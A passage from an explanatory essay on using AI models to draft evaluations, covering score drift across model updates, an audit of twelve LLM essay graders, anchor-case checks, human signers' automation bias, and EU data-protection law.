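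Programmes can also mix expert-scored answers into a rater's work, or adjust the later year's scores by the amount of the drift, as Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) explains. Drift can be tiny under this kind of supervision. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) estimates that three years of drift in one multi-state programme changed students' results by less than one point, on scales 432 to 582 points wide.

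Workplaces rarely have such controls. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied a company whose staff scored recordings of an AI system that conducts job interviews. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter one joined, the raw scores levelled off, hiding a real improvement of 0.53 standard deviations. These reviewers had a detailed scoring guide, which many managers lack.

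### One update moves everyone

When a vendor updates a model, every evaluation from that day on may follow a different standard under the same product name. Someone reading the file could miss this change, whereas a new manager's name would show that a different person had done the judging.

*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) notes that replacing a scoring engine raises the same comparability question as changing human raters, even if the new engine is better. *The Role of Robust Software in Automated Scoring* describes the conservative practice as updating engines rarely, on a schedule that everyone involved agreed to well in advance. General-purpose models change much faster. Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026.

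Customers may not know that the model has changed. Many request a model by a general name, which the provider can redirect to a newer version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has used several versions of the model under that name. Of the nine providers the paper examined, five documented a way to request one fixed version, and only two published a central list of which versions their general names currently led to. None of the nine gave outsiders enough information to verify which version they had received.

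*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 model services every hour for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes. Two of the companies involved replied that they couldn't share details. Such a change may not affect anyone's rating, but a customer has to test the software to find out.

### Twelve models and 2,377 essays

An audit published by Sunkavalli in August 2026 provides the fullest evidence on how much ratings can change. It treated AI models much as a testing company would treat newly hired raters. Twelve models from four companies each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays at least three times. The essays were for ENEM, a national exam marked from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays from a public American collection. The twelfth, Claude Sonnet 4, could not because its provider withdrew access for accounts like Sunkavalli's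 midway through the study.

On the Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 scored 30 points above the human scores on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below them. Claude's scores were therefore 219 points lower than Llama's, on average, for the same essays. Yet the two models' correlations with the human scores were almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.53, and the correlations for all twelve models fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation shows how well a model separates strong essays from weak ones, but it doesn't measure how severely the model marks, so taking 189 points off every essay wouldn't change it.

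On the English essays, the harshest and most lenient of the eleven models differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. Eleven raters will naturally differ more than two, but after adjusting for that, Sunkavalli found that the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters' did.

The panel included five pairs of older and newer models.

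| Change of model | Shift in average score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

All five shifts were too large to attribute to chance. Some raised scores and others lowered them, but no correlation fell. A vendor moving its customers from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 could have reported slightly better agreement, as measured by correlation, while scores dropped by an average of 133 points.

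Some of the hypotheses Sunkavalli committed to before collecting the data failed. One was that updates would shift severity but leave kappa unchanged. Kappa does react to severity, and it also changed in four of the five pairs, so an institution that tracks it would get some warning. Sunkavalli also tested whether correcting for severity would change which models agreed best with people, and found no reliable change, though the test could have missed differences in kappa smaller than about 0.11.

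### Halo

Sunkavalli measured halo by checking whether a model's scores for separate skills rose and fell together more than essay quality could explain. When models and people scored the same traits in the same American essays, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. In an earlier comparison, the models seemed to show as much halo as trained raters, or more, but it set the models' scores on Brazilian essays against people's scores on American ones. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

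In a test on six cheaper models, asking for each score in a separate request roughly halved the halo effect. An employer could have its software score teamwork and punctuality in separate requests.

### How good were the human scores?

The human scores for the Brazilian essays came from websites where students submit practice work. The collection has one set of scores per essay, with no information about who awarded them or how many people did. The claim that Sonnet 4.6 marked 189 points too harshly is therefore less secure than the claim that it marked 133 points more harshly than Sonnet 4.5. The second claim compares two models on the same essays and doesn't depend on human scores.

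The audit covered only essays, and all twelve models ran on one hosting platform. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the scoring instructions, the order of the models from harshest to most lenient stayed much the same in Portuguese but changed considerably in English. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones shifted some models' scores by more than half a standard deviation. An employer that edits its review template may therefore change the standard even if the vendor changes nothing.

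### What calibration can repair

Sunkavalli tested the kind of correction that Kucia and colleagues recommend, which calibrates a model's scores against a human-scored sample. With a pass mark of 600 and no correction, 56% of all the Brazilian essays passed on their human scores but failed on their scores from Amazon's Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheaper models. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-scored essays to estimate how far Nova Lite scored below humans on average, and adding that amount to its scores cut the share to 10%.

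The correction also raised the share of essays that passed on the model's score but failed on the human score, from 1% to 16%. After calibration, about a quarter of the pass-or-fail results still differed from the human results. Across all twelve models, the typical error fell only from 191 points to 160 because disagreements about individual essays remained. Sunkavalli concluded that none of these models should make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted, even after calibration.

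A single correction can also be wrong for people at either end of the scale. On two of the four sets of English essays, the models favored weak writers and were hardest on strong ones. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. Boyer (2018) used simulations in *Examining the Effects of Changes in Automated Rater Bias and Variability* and found that changes in an automated rater's bias made scores less comparable, particularly near the top and bottom. Employers tend to make their most serious decisions, on promotion and dismissal, about people who score there.

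### Repeating the question

A model may give the same essay a slightly different score each time. Across Sunkavalli's panel, repeated scores for one essay had a standard deviation of about 43 points. Averaging nine scores would cut that to about 14, because random variation in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of scores. But if the model scores essays 189 points too low, averaging more scores won't correct the error.

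In the audit, nine of the twelve models reached the usual standard of consistency with a single score, and the other three needed two. But consistent scores weren't necessarily accurate. On three of the four sets of English essays, even the best model came no closer to one human rater than a second human rater did. A manager who generates a draft three times and gets "lacks initiative" each time has learned that the software is consistent, but nothing more about the analyst.

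### Twenty anchor cases

If average ratings fall across a company this year, either the staff did worse or the software became stricter. An anchor set, which is a fixed set of old cases with fixed human scores, can distinguish between the two. Li (2026) points out in *Who Drifted* that only a change in the rater can change the software's ratings of these cases, because the work in them stays the same.

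Suppose an employer's software proposes a score out of 1,000 for each employee, and the employer keeps 20 anchor cases that the old model has scored. When the vendor announces an update, the new model scores the same cases. Its scores average 40 points lower than the old ones, and the case-by-case differences have a standard deviation of 60 points.

Standard error = 60 ÷ √20 = 13.4

t = −40 ÷ 13.4 = −3.0

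The standard error shows how much the average difference would typically vary from one set of 20 cases to another. With 20 cases, t would fall beyond 2.1 in either direction by chance alone only about one time in 20, so a value of −3.0 is good evidence that the new model is harsher. The size of the shift is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval is −68 to −12, so adding 40 points to everyone's score could overcorrect or leave much of the shift in place.

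In Sunkavalli's tests, a check of this kind with 20 essays had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger version shifts. Detecting the 19-point change in Claude Opus took about 100 essays. An employer should therefore decide the smallest shift that would matter before choosing the number of cases.

The way the employer picks the cases can also distort the comparison. If it chooses many that the old model scored very high, some of those scores will have been high by chance and will tend to fall on a second scoring, even if the standard is the same. Donoghue and Sgammato give an example in which identical scoring behavior looks stable, stricter or more lenient depending only on the mix of old scores in the sample. The employer can avoid this by choosing cases without looking at the old model's scores, or by having the old model score them again just before the switch.

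Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. A test that wrongly signals a change 5% of the time has about a 46% chance of doing so at least once in twelve monthly checks. Li found that repeating an ordinary test each time a new result arrived produced false alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. A stricter limit reduces false alarms, but with 20 cases and a limit suited to monthly checks, only differences above about 44 points would count, so the employer would miss the 40-point shift. The employer would do better to test after each known update and on a few fixed dates, or to use a method like Li's that remains valid however often the results are checked.

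### Shifts that no correction can fix

With an average change of −40 points and a standard deviation of 60, about five of the 20 employees in the anchor cases would probably have scored higher under the new model. Adding 40 points to everyone's score would raise theirs even further.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) separates three problems that an average score can hide. The whole scale may shift, which calibration can correct. The order of cases may change, in which case someone has to score them again. Or the scores may bunch so tightly that they no longer distinguish between cases, in which case the institution shouldn't use the new model for that task.

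Bunching was extreme in one test where older and newer models rated research proposals. The newer version of Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each one, so a person reading a single result would have had no reason to suspect a problem. If a drafting tool failed in this way, each manager would see a detailed paragraph and an unremarkable rating, and only someone who compared many files would notice.

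The newer version of Qwen was more lenient than the old one by about a third of a standard deviation, so updates did not always make a model harsher. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 scores on well-chosen anchor cases are enough to tell which of the three problems an update has caused.

### Two employees, a year apart

Suppose the analyst gets her review in December 2025, and a colleague who has done equally good work gets one in December 2026, after the AI model has been updated. If the new model is harsher by the same proportion as Sonnet 4.6 was, the colleague's rating will be about half a point lower on a scale from 1 to 5. If the company cuts jobs in 2027 and compares the two files, the colleague will look worse. The analyst would have a similar problem if her own rating fell after an update, because a reader would think her work had declined.

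A change of model is less risky for people reviewed in the same month with the same model, because a uniform shift in ratings doesn't change their ranking. The risk comes from comparing ratings across years, updating the model in the middle of a review cycle, and using fixed cut-offs, such as a minimum rating for a bonus.

An employer could fairly reply that its ratings were never comparable, because managers differ so much. The 133-point drop equals about 0.74 of a standard deviation of the human scores, close to the 0.79 between Zhang and Esposito's two reviewers, so one update can matter roughly as much as swapping one reviewer for another. But the company's managers don't all change on the same day, and later readers can at least see who signed.

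### What the file needs to include

A label such as "drafted with AI" doesn't help here, and neither does the product's name, which can stay the same through several models. A useful entry would give the exact model version, the version of the template or instructions, the date of the draft, and the result of the latest anchor check. For example:

"This evaluation was drafted on 9 December 2026 using the model version of 14 September 2026 and template 3. In the anchor check of 1 December, scores on 20 cases averaged 40 points below the 2025 standard. No correction was applied."

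Someone comparing this review with last year's would know not to read a 40-point drop as a decline in performance. The anchor result is the most valuable part, because the employer can produce it without relying on the vendor's account of which model it supplied. If the employer applies a correction, the file should also keep the uncorrected score so that a later reader can undo a bad adjustment.

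An employer can avoid the problem for a while by staying with one version. But providers retire models, as Sunkavalli discovered, and the employer may have good reasons to want a newer one. Before switching, it should run both versions on the anchor cases, because it may not have access to the old one afterwards.

### Anchor cases for written comments

An update can change a model's comments as much as its scores. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had older and newer models review papers submitted to the ICLR conference. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 62% of 183 randomly chosen papers favorably, compared with 10% for Opus 5.5. In a smaller test, telling both versions that the conference accepts about 30% of papers didn't close the gap. The two versions still ranked papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on another set of 57.

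Guo then removed every score and recommendation from the reviews of 79 papers and asked a third model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to rate the papers from the remaining criticism. It rated more than a third of the papers favorably when it read the older version's reviews, and 1% when it read the newer version's. Most of this gap remained after the reviews were rewritten to remove evaluative wording. The rewritten reviews from the newer version listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 from the older one. GPT-6.1 Sol also checked these criticisms for 30 of the papers against the papers themselves, and found support for 83% of the newer version's criticisms and 87% of the older version's.

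Checking each sentence for accuracy would therefore miss much of the change. If one year's software mentions two real faults in an analyst's work and the next year's mentions five, a manager could confirm all of them, and the second review would still seem much worse.

To monitor this, an employer could keep 20 sets of notes from past reviews, with the names removed, and store the drafts that the current model writes from them. After an update, the new model writes drafts from the same notes. Several managers read both sets of drafts without knowing which model wrote which. They record the rating each draft implies, as in the validation study outlined earlier, and count its criticisms. The employer can then apply the same paired calculation as before to the implied ratings. Because the same managers read both sets together, a change in their own standards since last year can't explain any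 difference.

Using AI as the reader would be cheaper, but its judgments can depend on the model version and what it is given to read. In one of Guo's tests, Opus 5.5 rated the same criticism more favorably than Opus 4.6 did when given only the text, but less favorably when also given the paper. The employer should at least have the same version read both sets of drafts under the same conditions.

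Real notes make better anchors than invented ones. Zhang and Yang found that Google's newer Gemma model was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on an anchor set that included chosen good and flawed cases. On a broader pool, it was stricter by only 0.11, a difference that could have been chance. The employer should also keep the anchors private, because a model may already know cases that have appeared online. When given only the titles of published conference submissions, Opus 5.5 correctly named the first author of 27.

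Anchor cases go out of date as jobs change, and notes on a 2025 analyst may eventually no longer resemble anyone's work. Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* warns that the quality of machine scores falls when the people taking a test change. A fixed set of old cases won't reveal that decline. The employer should therefore replace a few anchors each year, and run the new cases alongside the old ones before retiring any, to keep a link to the earlier standard.

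## Do signers catch the errors?

Bias audits and anchor cases test the software, but only a signer can keep a bad sentence about a particular person out of the file. In 2026 Adams et al. tested how signers judge AI-assisted work. They gave 80 reports to 92 American police supervisors, who had an average of almost 22 years' experience approving reports. Officers had written 20 of the reports with Axon's Draft One, and the supervisors did no better than a coin flip at identifying them. They rated the AI-assisted reports less accurate (p = .038), yet they approved about 22% of both kinds.

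The supervisors turned down nearly four reports in five, about the rate earlier research found for first submissions in real departments. But how accurate they thought a report was doesn't seem to have affected whether they approved it. A department's supervisors could therefore send back most of what they read, and the department could still file less accurate reports as readily as more accurate ones.

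The supervisors also rated the AI-assisted reports less complete. Draft One works from a transcript of the camera's audio, so it leaves out whatever the officer saw but nobody mentioned. The supervisors noticed the gap and approved the reports anyway. In RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast transcript, Ian Adams, one of the researchers, says officers often get into trouble under cross-examination over missing or wrong facts, but Adams has yet to see it happen over a misspelled word.

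The ACLU finds the ratings somewhat reassuring, because they suggest that experienced managers aren't fooled by fluent writing. But a report enters the file once a supervisor approves it, even if the supervisor doubts its accuracy.

The accuracy result is fairly weak on its own. The researchers compared the reports on six dimensions, and if the two kinds were really equal, at least one of six independent tests would reach p = .038 about a fifth of the time. All six differences went against the AI-assisted reports, which is harder to explain by chance, but a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a report influences every score, could have contributed.

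The equal approval rates also don't rule out that AI assistance made approval less likely. Adams estimates that AI assistance lowered a report's perceived accuracy from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. If approval had followed perceived accuracy exactly, the rate for AI-assisted reports would have dropped from 22% to roughly 13%. The supervisors made 354 assessments. If a quarter of them concerned AI-assisted reports, the margin of error on the difference in approval rates is about 10 percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a drop of that size.

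Like the manager's manager who signs the analyst's review, the supervisors hadn't seen the events themselves. But camera footage could show whether a report was accurate, whereas a manager's manager who doubts that the analyst lacks initiative can only ask the manager who kept that sentence.

### Four planted errors

Researchers can measure what share of errors signers catch only if they know where the errors are. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes an experiment in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients and edited them as they saw fit. Four drafts contained serious errors: one misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on Covid vaccination, one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

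PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* tested 20 physicians on AI drafts containing four errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. An institution that logs edits would count those physicians as active reviewers, but an edit doesn't show that a physician checked the part that mattered.

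The 65% figure comes from only 20 physicians, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The study was also a simulation, so a physician could hurry without harming anyone. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, which should have given the physicians more reason for suspicion than most real software does.

Unlike these physicians, whose patients were invented, the analyst's manager remembers her and may notice a claim that doesn't fit. But each planted error had a definite correction, and a physician who had missed the misspelled drug name would presumably have accepted the correction at once. A manager challenged about "lacks initiative" can defend the phrase and may come to believe it. The experiment is therefore a good guide to how signers handle wrong dates and names, but a poor one to how they handle characterisations.

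### Why careful people miss things

AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, explains such misses with older research on automation. People monitor a system less closely when it is usually right, and their vigilance declines over time. They also scrutinize a suggestion less when it agrees with what they already suspect. Automation bias gets worse under time pressure, and that pressure is often why an institution bought the software. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, said on RTI International's podcast that officers are vigilant with a new tool at first and then get comfortable.

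But trust in AI can't be the whole explanation, because signers also edit AI text more lightly when they don't know where it came from. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, compared two summaries for each of 100 hospital stays at NYU Langone Health in New York, one written by the doctors who had treated the patient and one by AI. Ten trainee doctors spent ten minutes on each patient's record, then had three minutes to improve each summary without being told its source. On average, they changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the doctors' text.

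Small and colleagues took the lighter editing as a sign that the AI summaries were better. Senior doctors who compared the edited versions found the AI versions more complete and rated the two kinds about equal overall. But the AI versions contained slightly more false statements.

| Which edited summary had fewer false statements? | Share of 200 comparisons |
|---|---|
| No difference | 64.5% |
| The doctors' | 26.0% |
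| The AI's | 9.5% |

Most of these differences were small, and the senior doctors often blamed awkward wording or events in the wrong order. They rated only the edited versions, so nobody knows how many false statements the AI drafts contained or what share the trainees caught. The software used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and had to summarise its own summaries, which newer models don't need to do.

William Small, who led the research, told Becker's Hospital Review that AI can persuade clinicians that what they are reading is correct (*How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*). The trainees didn't know when they were reading AI-written text, so their trust probably came largely from the writing itself. An editor has less reason to stop and reconsider when a summary reads smoothly. A staff review with every box neatly filled in could have the same effect on a manager, even if the box for development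 areas might have been better left empty.

Training doesn't remove the problem. In a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases.

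Physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the altered advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If these scores cover all six cases and the harm was confined to the three altered ones, the loss on those three was about 28 points. Every physician in the trial had training and AI advice, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse or whether the trained ones would have done better without the advice.

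A diagnosis is more like a characterisation than a drug name is, because diagnoses and characterisations both infer something hidden from visible signs. But experts had agreed on a marking guide for these cases, and in real life a blood test or the course of the illness often settles a diagnosis, whereas no test can settle whether the analyst has initiative.

### When no single choice is wrong

Signers have even less evidence of an error when each individual judgment looks reasonable. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. The 16 jobs ranged from computer systems analyst to housekeeper, according to the University of Washington (2025), and the candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. Without AI, or with neutral AI, people picked white and non-white candidates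 at equal rates. When the recommendations favored one race, people's choices did too. They followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time, HR Dive reports.

Since the candidates were equally qualified, no single choice was a mistake. A supervisor who checked one decision would have found a qualified candidate and a plausible reason for choosing him. The bias was visible only across the whole set of choices. The experiment is therefore more relevant to evaluative judgments than the medical ones are, because several descriptions of an employee can often seem fair, and a signer has little reason to reject whichever one the software offers.

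The 90% figure probably overstates how readily people defer to AI when more is at stake for them. The participants were choosing between equal candidates they knew only on paper, and accepting a suggestion is a sensible way to break such a tie if the suggestion is neutral. A manager who has worked with someone for a year has more knowledge to check the draft against.

Researchers can't easily repeat the physicians' experiment with staff reviews, because they would need agreement on which drafts are bad, and even doctors rarely have that. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages*, 16 primary care physicians rated replies to patients, some drafted by AI and others by health professionals. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, agreement between physicians who rated the same reply was 0.11 on the quality of its information, 0.09 on its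 style and 0.01 on whether they could use it. Agreement may have been low partly because the replies were similar in quality, so there were few differences to agree on. The senior doctors at NYU Langone gave exactly the same rating only 26% to 47% of the time, depending on which quality they were judging.

Researchers could plant errors in a staff review, such as a false date, another employee's project or a trait that the notes contradict, and count how many a manager caught. But they couldn't say whether the manager should have deleted a judgment such as "lacks initiative", because two sensible managers might disagree about it.

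### A zero out of seven

When the usual checks miss an AI scoring error, a teacher may notice it. In 2025, a third-grade teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, spotted an error in the AI scoring of the state's school tests before the state or its contractor did, according to ClassCloud, a newsletter on AI in schools. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* reports that a technical fault gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, usually affecting one or two students in each of 145 districts.

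The teacher's pupils had received scores that didn't match their essays. When Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, rescored three of the essays, one score changed by one point, another by two, and the third rose from zero to six out of seven. Third-graders can earn four points for developing their ideas and three for their use of English, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*. A zero means a pupil earned no points for either, so a teacher who knows that the child can write will want to see the essay, but a one-point error is much less likely to prompt anyone to look.

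People read 10% of the essays, according to *An open letter about AI grading children's essays*, by jimkang. If that tenth was a random sample, it would have included about 140 of the faulty scores among 75,000 essays, too few to change the overall agreement between the software and the human readers by much. Such a sample can show that a scoring system works well in general and still fail to protect the pupil who got a zero.

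The Lowell teacher hadn't signed the scores and had no reason to defend them. The teacher could also compare the essay with its score, and the state gave districts a set period to report problems. An employee may notice an error in her review just as quickly, but she has nothing like the essay to use as evidence. If she objects to "lacks initiative", her manager can treat the objection as a difference of opinion.

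### A thousand drafts

These studies allow a rough estimate of how many errors reach the file. The best source for the share of drafts with a serious error is a pilot at the University of California, Davis, which *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes. In two months of 2024, 31 physicians used AI to draft 7,545 clinic notes from recorded conversations. They rated 356 of the drafts and found that 19 (5.3%) contained errors that could have caused serious harm. One draft falsely stated that a patient had diabetes, and another added an instruction to take aspirin for ankle pain.

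Suppose an institution produces 1,000 drafts and 5% of them have a serious error. If signers miss 65% of these, the lowest miss rate for any of the four planted errors, about 33 of the 50 flawed drafts would get past them.

Drafts with a serious error = 1,000 × 0.05 = 50

Errors filed = 50 × 0.65 = 32.5, or about 33

Signers catch about 17 of the roughly 50 serious errors, so about one in 30 of the records they vouch for still contains one. The two rates behind this estimate come from different doctors doing different tasks, so it indicates only the likely scale of the problem. We have no matching figure for records that people write alone, so we can't tell from the 33 missed errors whether AI made the records worse.

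| Drafts with a serious error | Share that signers miss | Errors filed per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 65% | 33 |
| 5% | 33% | 17 |
| 1% | 65% | 7 |
| 1% | 90% | 9 |

The last row assumes that signers become complacent as the software improves. If better software cuts serious errors to 1% and signers miss nine out of ten of them, the institution still files far fewer errors than before, and fewer than if it had kept the old software and its signers had become twice as good at catching errors. An institution with limited money may therefore gain more from better drafts than from closer reading, at least for errors that somebody can identify.

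At these rates, a manager with twelve reviews a year would get a seriously faulty draft about every 20 months and catch one about every five years. The drafts would seem fine to that manager for years at a time. This may be why the social workers interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute had seen errors in colleagues' records but not in their own.

A second signer who also missed 65% of the errors would bring the 33 down to about 21, but only if the two tended to miss different errors. They would often miss the same ones, because a false statement that seemed plausible to the manager will probably seem plausible to the manager's manager too.

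The count also leaves out errors that spread after signing. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, note that people copy and summarise signed medical notes, and that other AI tools read them, so a small error can grow as it moves through a patient's record. If each of the 33 faulty records passes its error on to one later record that nobody checks against the original, 66 records will be faulty.

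The 5% figure is probably too low for characterisations. In the invented comment on Maya, four of the seven claims went beyond the teacher's notes. The physicians at Davis were looking for mistakes that could harm a patient, and they could compare the draft with a conversation usually held only a few hours earlier. They reported biased wording in only four of the 356 notes, but such bias rarely shows in a single note.

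### Signers who do change the draft

Human review can catch many errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The physicians in the simulation, by contrast, missed most of the planted errors.

The type of error may explain part of the difference. Speech recognition tends to produce the wrong word, which often makes no sense in its sentence. The review warns that omissions are harder to spot, because the reader has to realise that something is absent. Signers are worst at finding the errors that matter most in an evaluation. "Would benefit from showing more initiative" makes sense in a staff review even if it is wrong, and omitting the other team's late figures leaves no visible gap.

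Many clinicians edit heavily. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 41% of the 141 who used these tools said they corrected nearly all of their AI notes, while 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. In the same survey, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of their notes. These figures are self-reported, but the Davis pilot measured editing directly. The average share of the AI's words that each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, even though all of them used the same software in the same health system.

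At Davis, physicians left 143 of 960 notes, nearly 15%, unedited. Many of these may have needed no changes, since the physicians found no fault in about two-thirds of the drafts they rated. But if serious errors were as common in the unedited notes as in the rated drafts, seven or eight of the 143 would have contained one.

Clinicians often reject AI drafts altogether. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the replies drafted for them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found the same low uptake in other pilots, and almost all the drafts that clinicians did use needed editing. However, a manager who has to fill in every box of an annual review has more reason to keep a draft than a doctor who can type two lines instead or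 not reply at all.

Rejecting an unhelpful draft also takes a different skill from noticing a false sentence in a helpful one. As drafts improve, signers will reject fewer of them and depend more on noticing errors. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes research in which adapting drafts to each physician's writing style made them 33% more accurate and cut editing by 26%. Less editing reflected better drafts in that case, but a draft in the signer's own style may also be harder to read critically. Workleap's review tool also copies the reviewer's style, so a manager could easily mistake the software's opinion of the analyst for their own.

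The police in Manchester, New Hampshire, seem to have checked their drafts. Matthew Barter, the lieutenant who helped run the trial there, thinks Draft One saved no time partly because officers were verifying and correcting its reports. He also told Proof News, in *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, that with AI there is "a lot less thinking to do". Both could be true if officers correct names and times but rely on the software for what belongs in the report, which is the part that most needs their judgment.

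Research on recruitment also gives some grounds for optimism. In *Better Together* (2025), finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. The AI interviews gave selectors new information, though passing an interview isn't the same as doing the job well. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) used data from a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters produced lists of candidates that were fairer to both sexes than the AI's lists, especially when they deliberated for longer. But those recruiters had searched the database themselves, so the result doesn't show whether they would have found the faults in lists the AI had already made.

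## What would make human review more than a signature?

A signature doesn't show how closely the signer checked the draft. It is good evidence of a real check only if the signer knew about the person or events from a source other than the draft, had access to the source material, had enough time to compare it with the draft, and could reject the draft without a penalty.

### Why each condition matters

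*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The researchers suspect that some of the success came from participants answering for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model.

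The analyst's manager remembers the planning meetings and can often do the first. The manager's manager wasn't at them and can mostly do only the second. Recchia and colleagues expect people's advantage to shrink as models become more capable. It should last longer in staff reviews, because even a better model has no information about what happened in a meeting unless somebody provides it.

The manager needs the page of notes as well as memory, because by December they may have forgotten that another team delayed one of the late reports. Comparing the notes with the draft takes time, and a manager who finds a problem must be able to act on it. Even a manager with full authority to reject a draft may miss a deadline by doing so. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, held that reviewers must feel confident that nobody will penalise them for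 overriding a system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019).

Meeting all four conditions doesn't guarantee a good check. The AI-trained physicians in the 2025 trial had the case descriptions and were free to ignore ChatGPT, but bad advice still lowered their scores.

### A 20-second approval

Time is the easiest condition to check. Suppose the analyst's evaluation is 600 words long and her manager reads at 240 words a minute:

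Reading time = 600 ÷ 240 = 2.5 minutes

A manager who reads 240 words a minute and approves a 600-word evaluation 20 seconds after opening it has had time to read only about 80 words. Even someone who reads twice as fast would need 75 seconds to finish it. The manager therefore can't have read the whole evaluation before approving it, unless they had already read the text elsewhere, such as in a word processor. An employer should rule that out before accusing anyone.

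A long visit proves much less than a short one, because a manager who keeps the window open for ten minutes may be reading carefully or taking a phone call. If managers learn that the system flags anything under 2.5 minutes, some will leave the window open. And 2.5 minutes is only enough time to read the evaluation, not to check it against the notes.

### When EU law looks past the signature

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The EU Court of Justice's 2023 ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA case, made it less safe for institutions to assume that a signature always takes a decision outside this rule.

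SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA to explain what it held about her. SCHUFA described its methods only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and said its clients made the actual decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't because it generally doesn't have the information.

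The ruling depended on how lenders behaved. Verfassungsblog (2023) points to the German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. An employer's approval log could supply similar evidence. If managers approve nearly every rating the software proposes, and a low rating nearly always costs someone a bonus, an employee could argue that the software made the decision.

The argument would be harder to make about the sentence on the analyst's initiative, because the court was considering a number that one company sent to another, not a paragraph that a manager could rewrite. The sentence also may not affect her significantly until someone uses it to deny her a project or a job. But the GDPR's preamble lists performance at work among the personal qualities that automated processing may evaluate, so staff ratings are clearly the kind of case the rule addresses.

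If Article 22 applies, the decision is unlawful unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The person doesn't have to object for the decision to be unlawful.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

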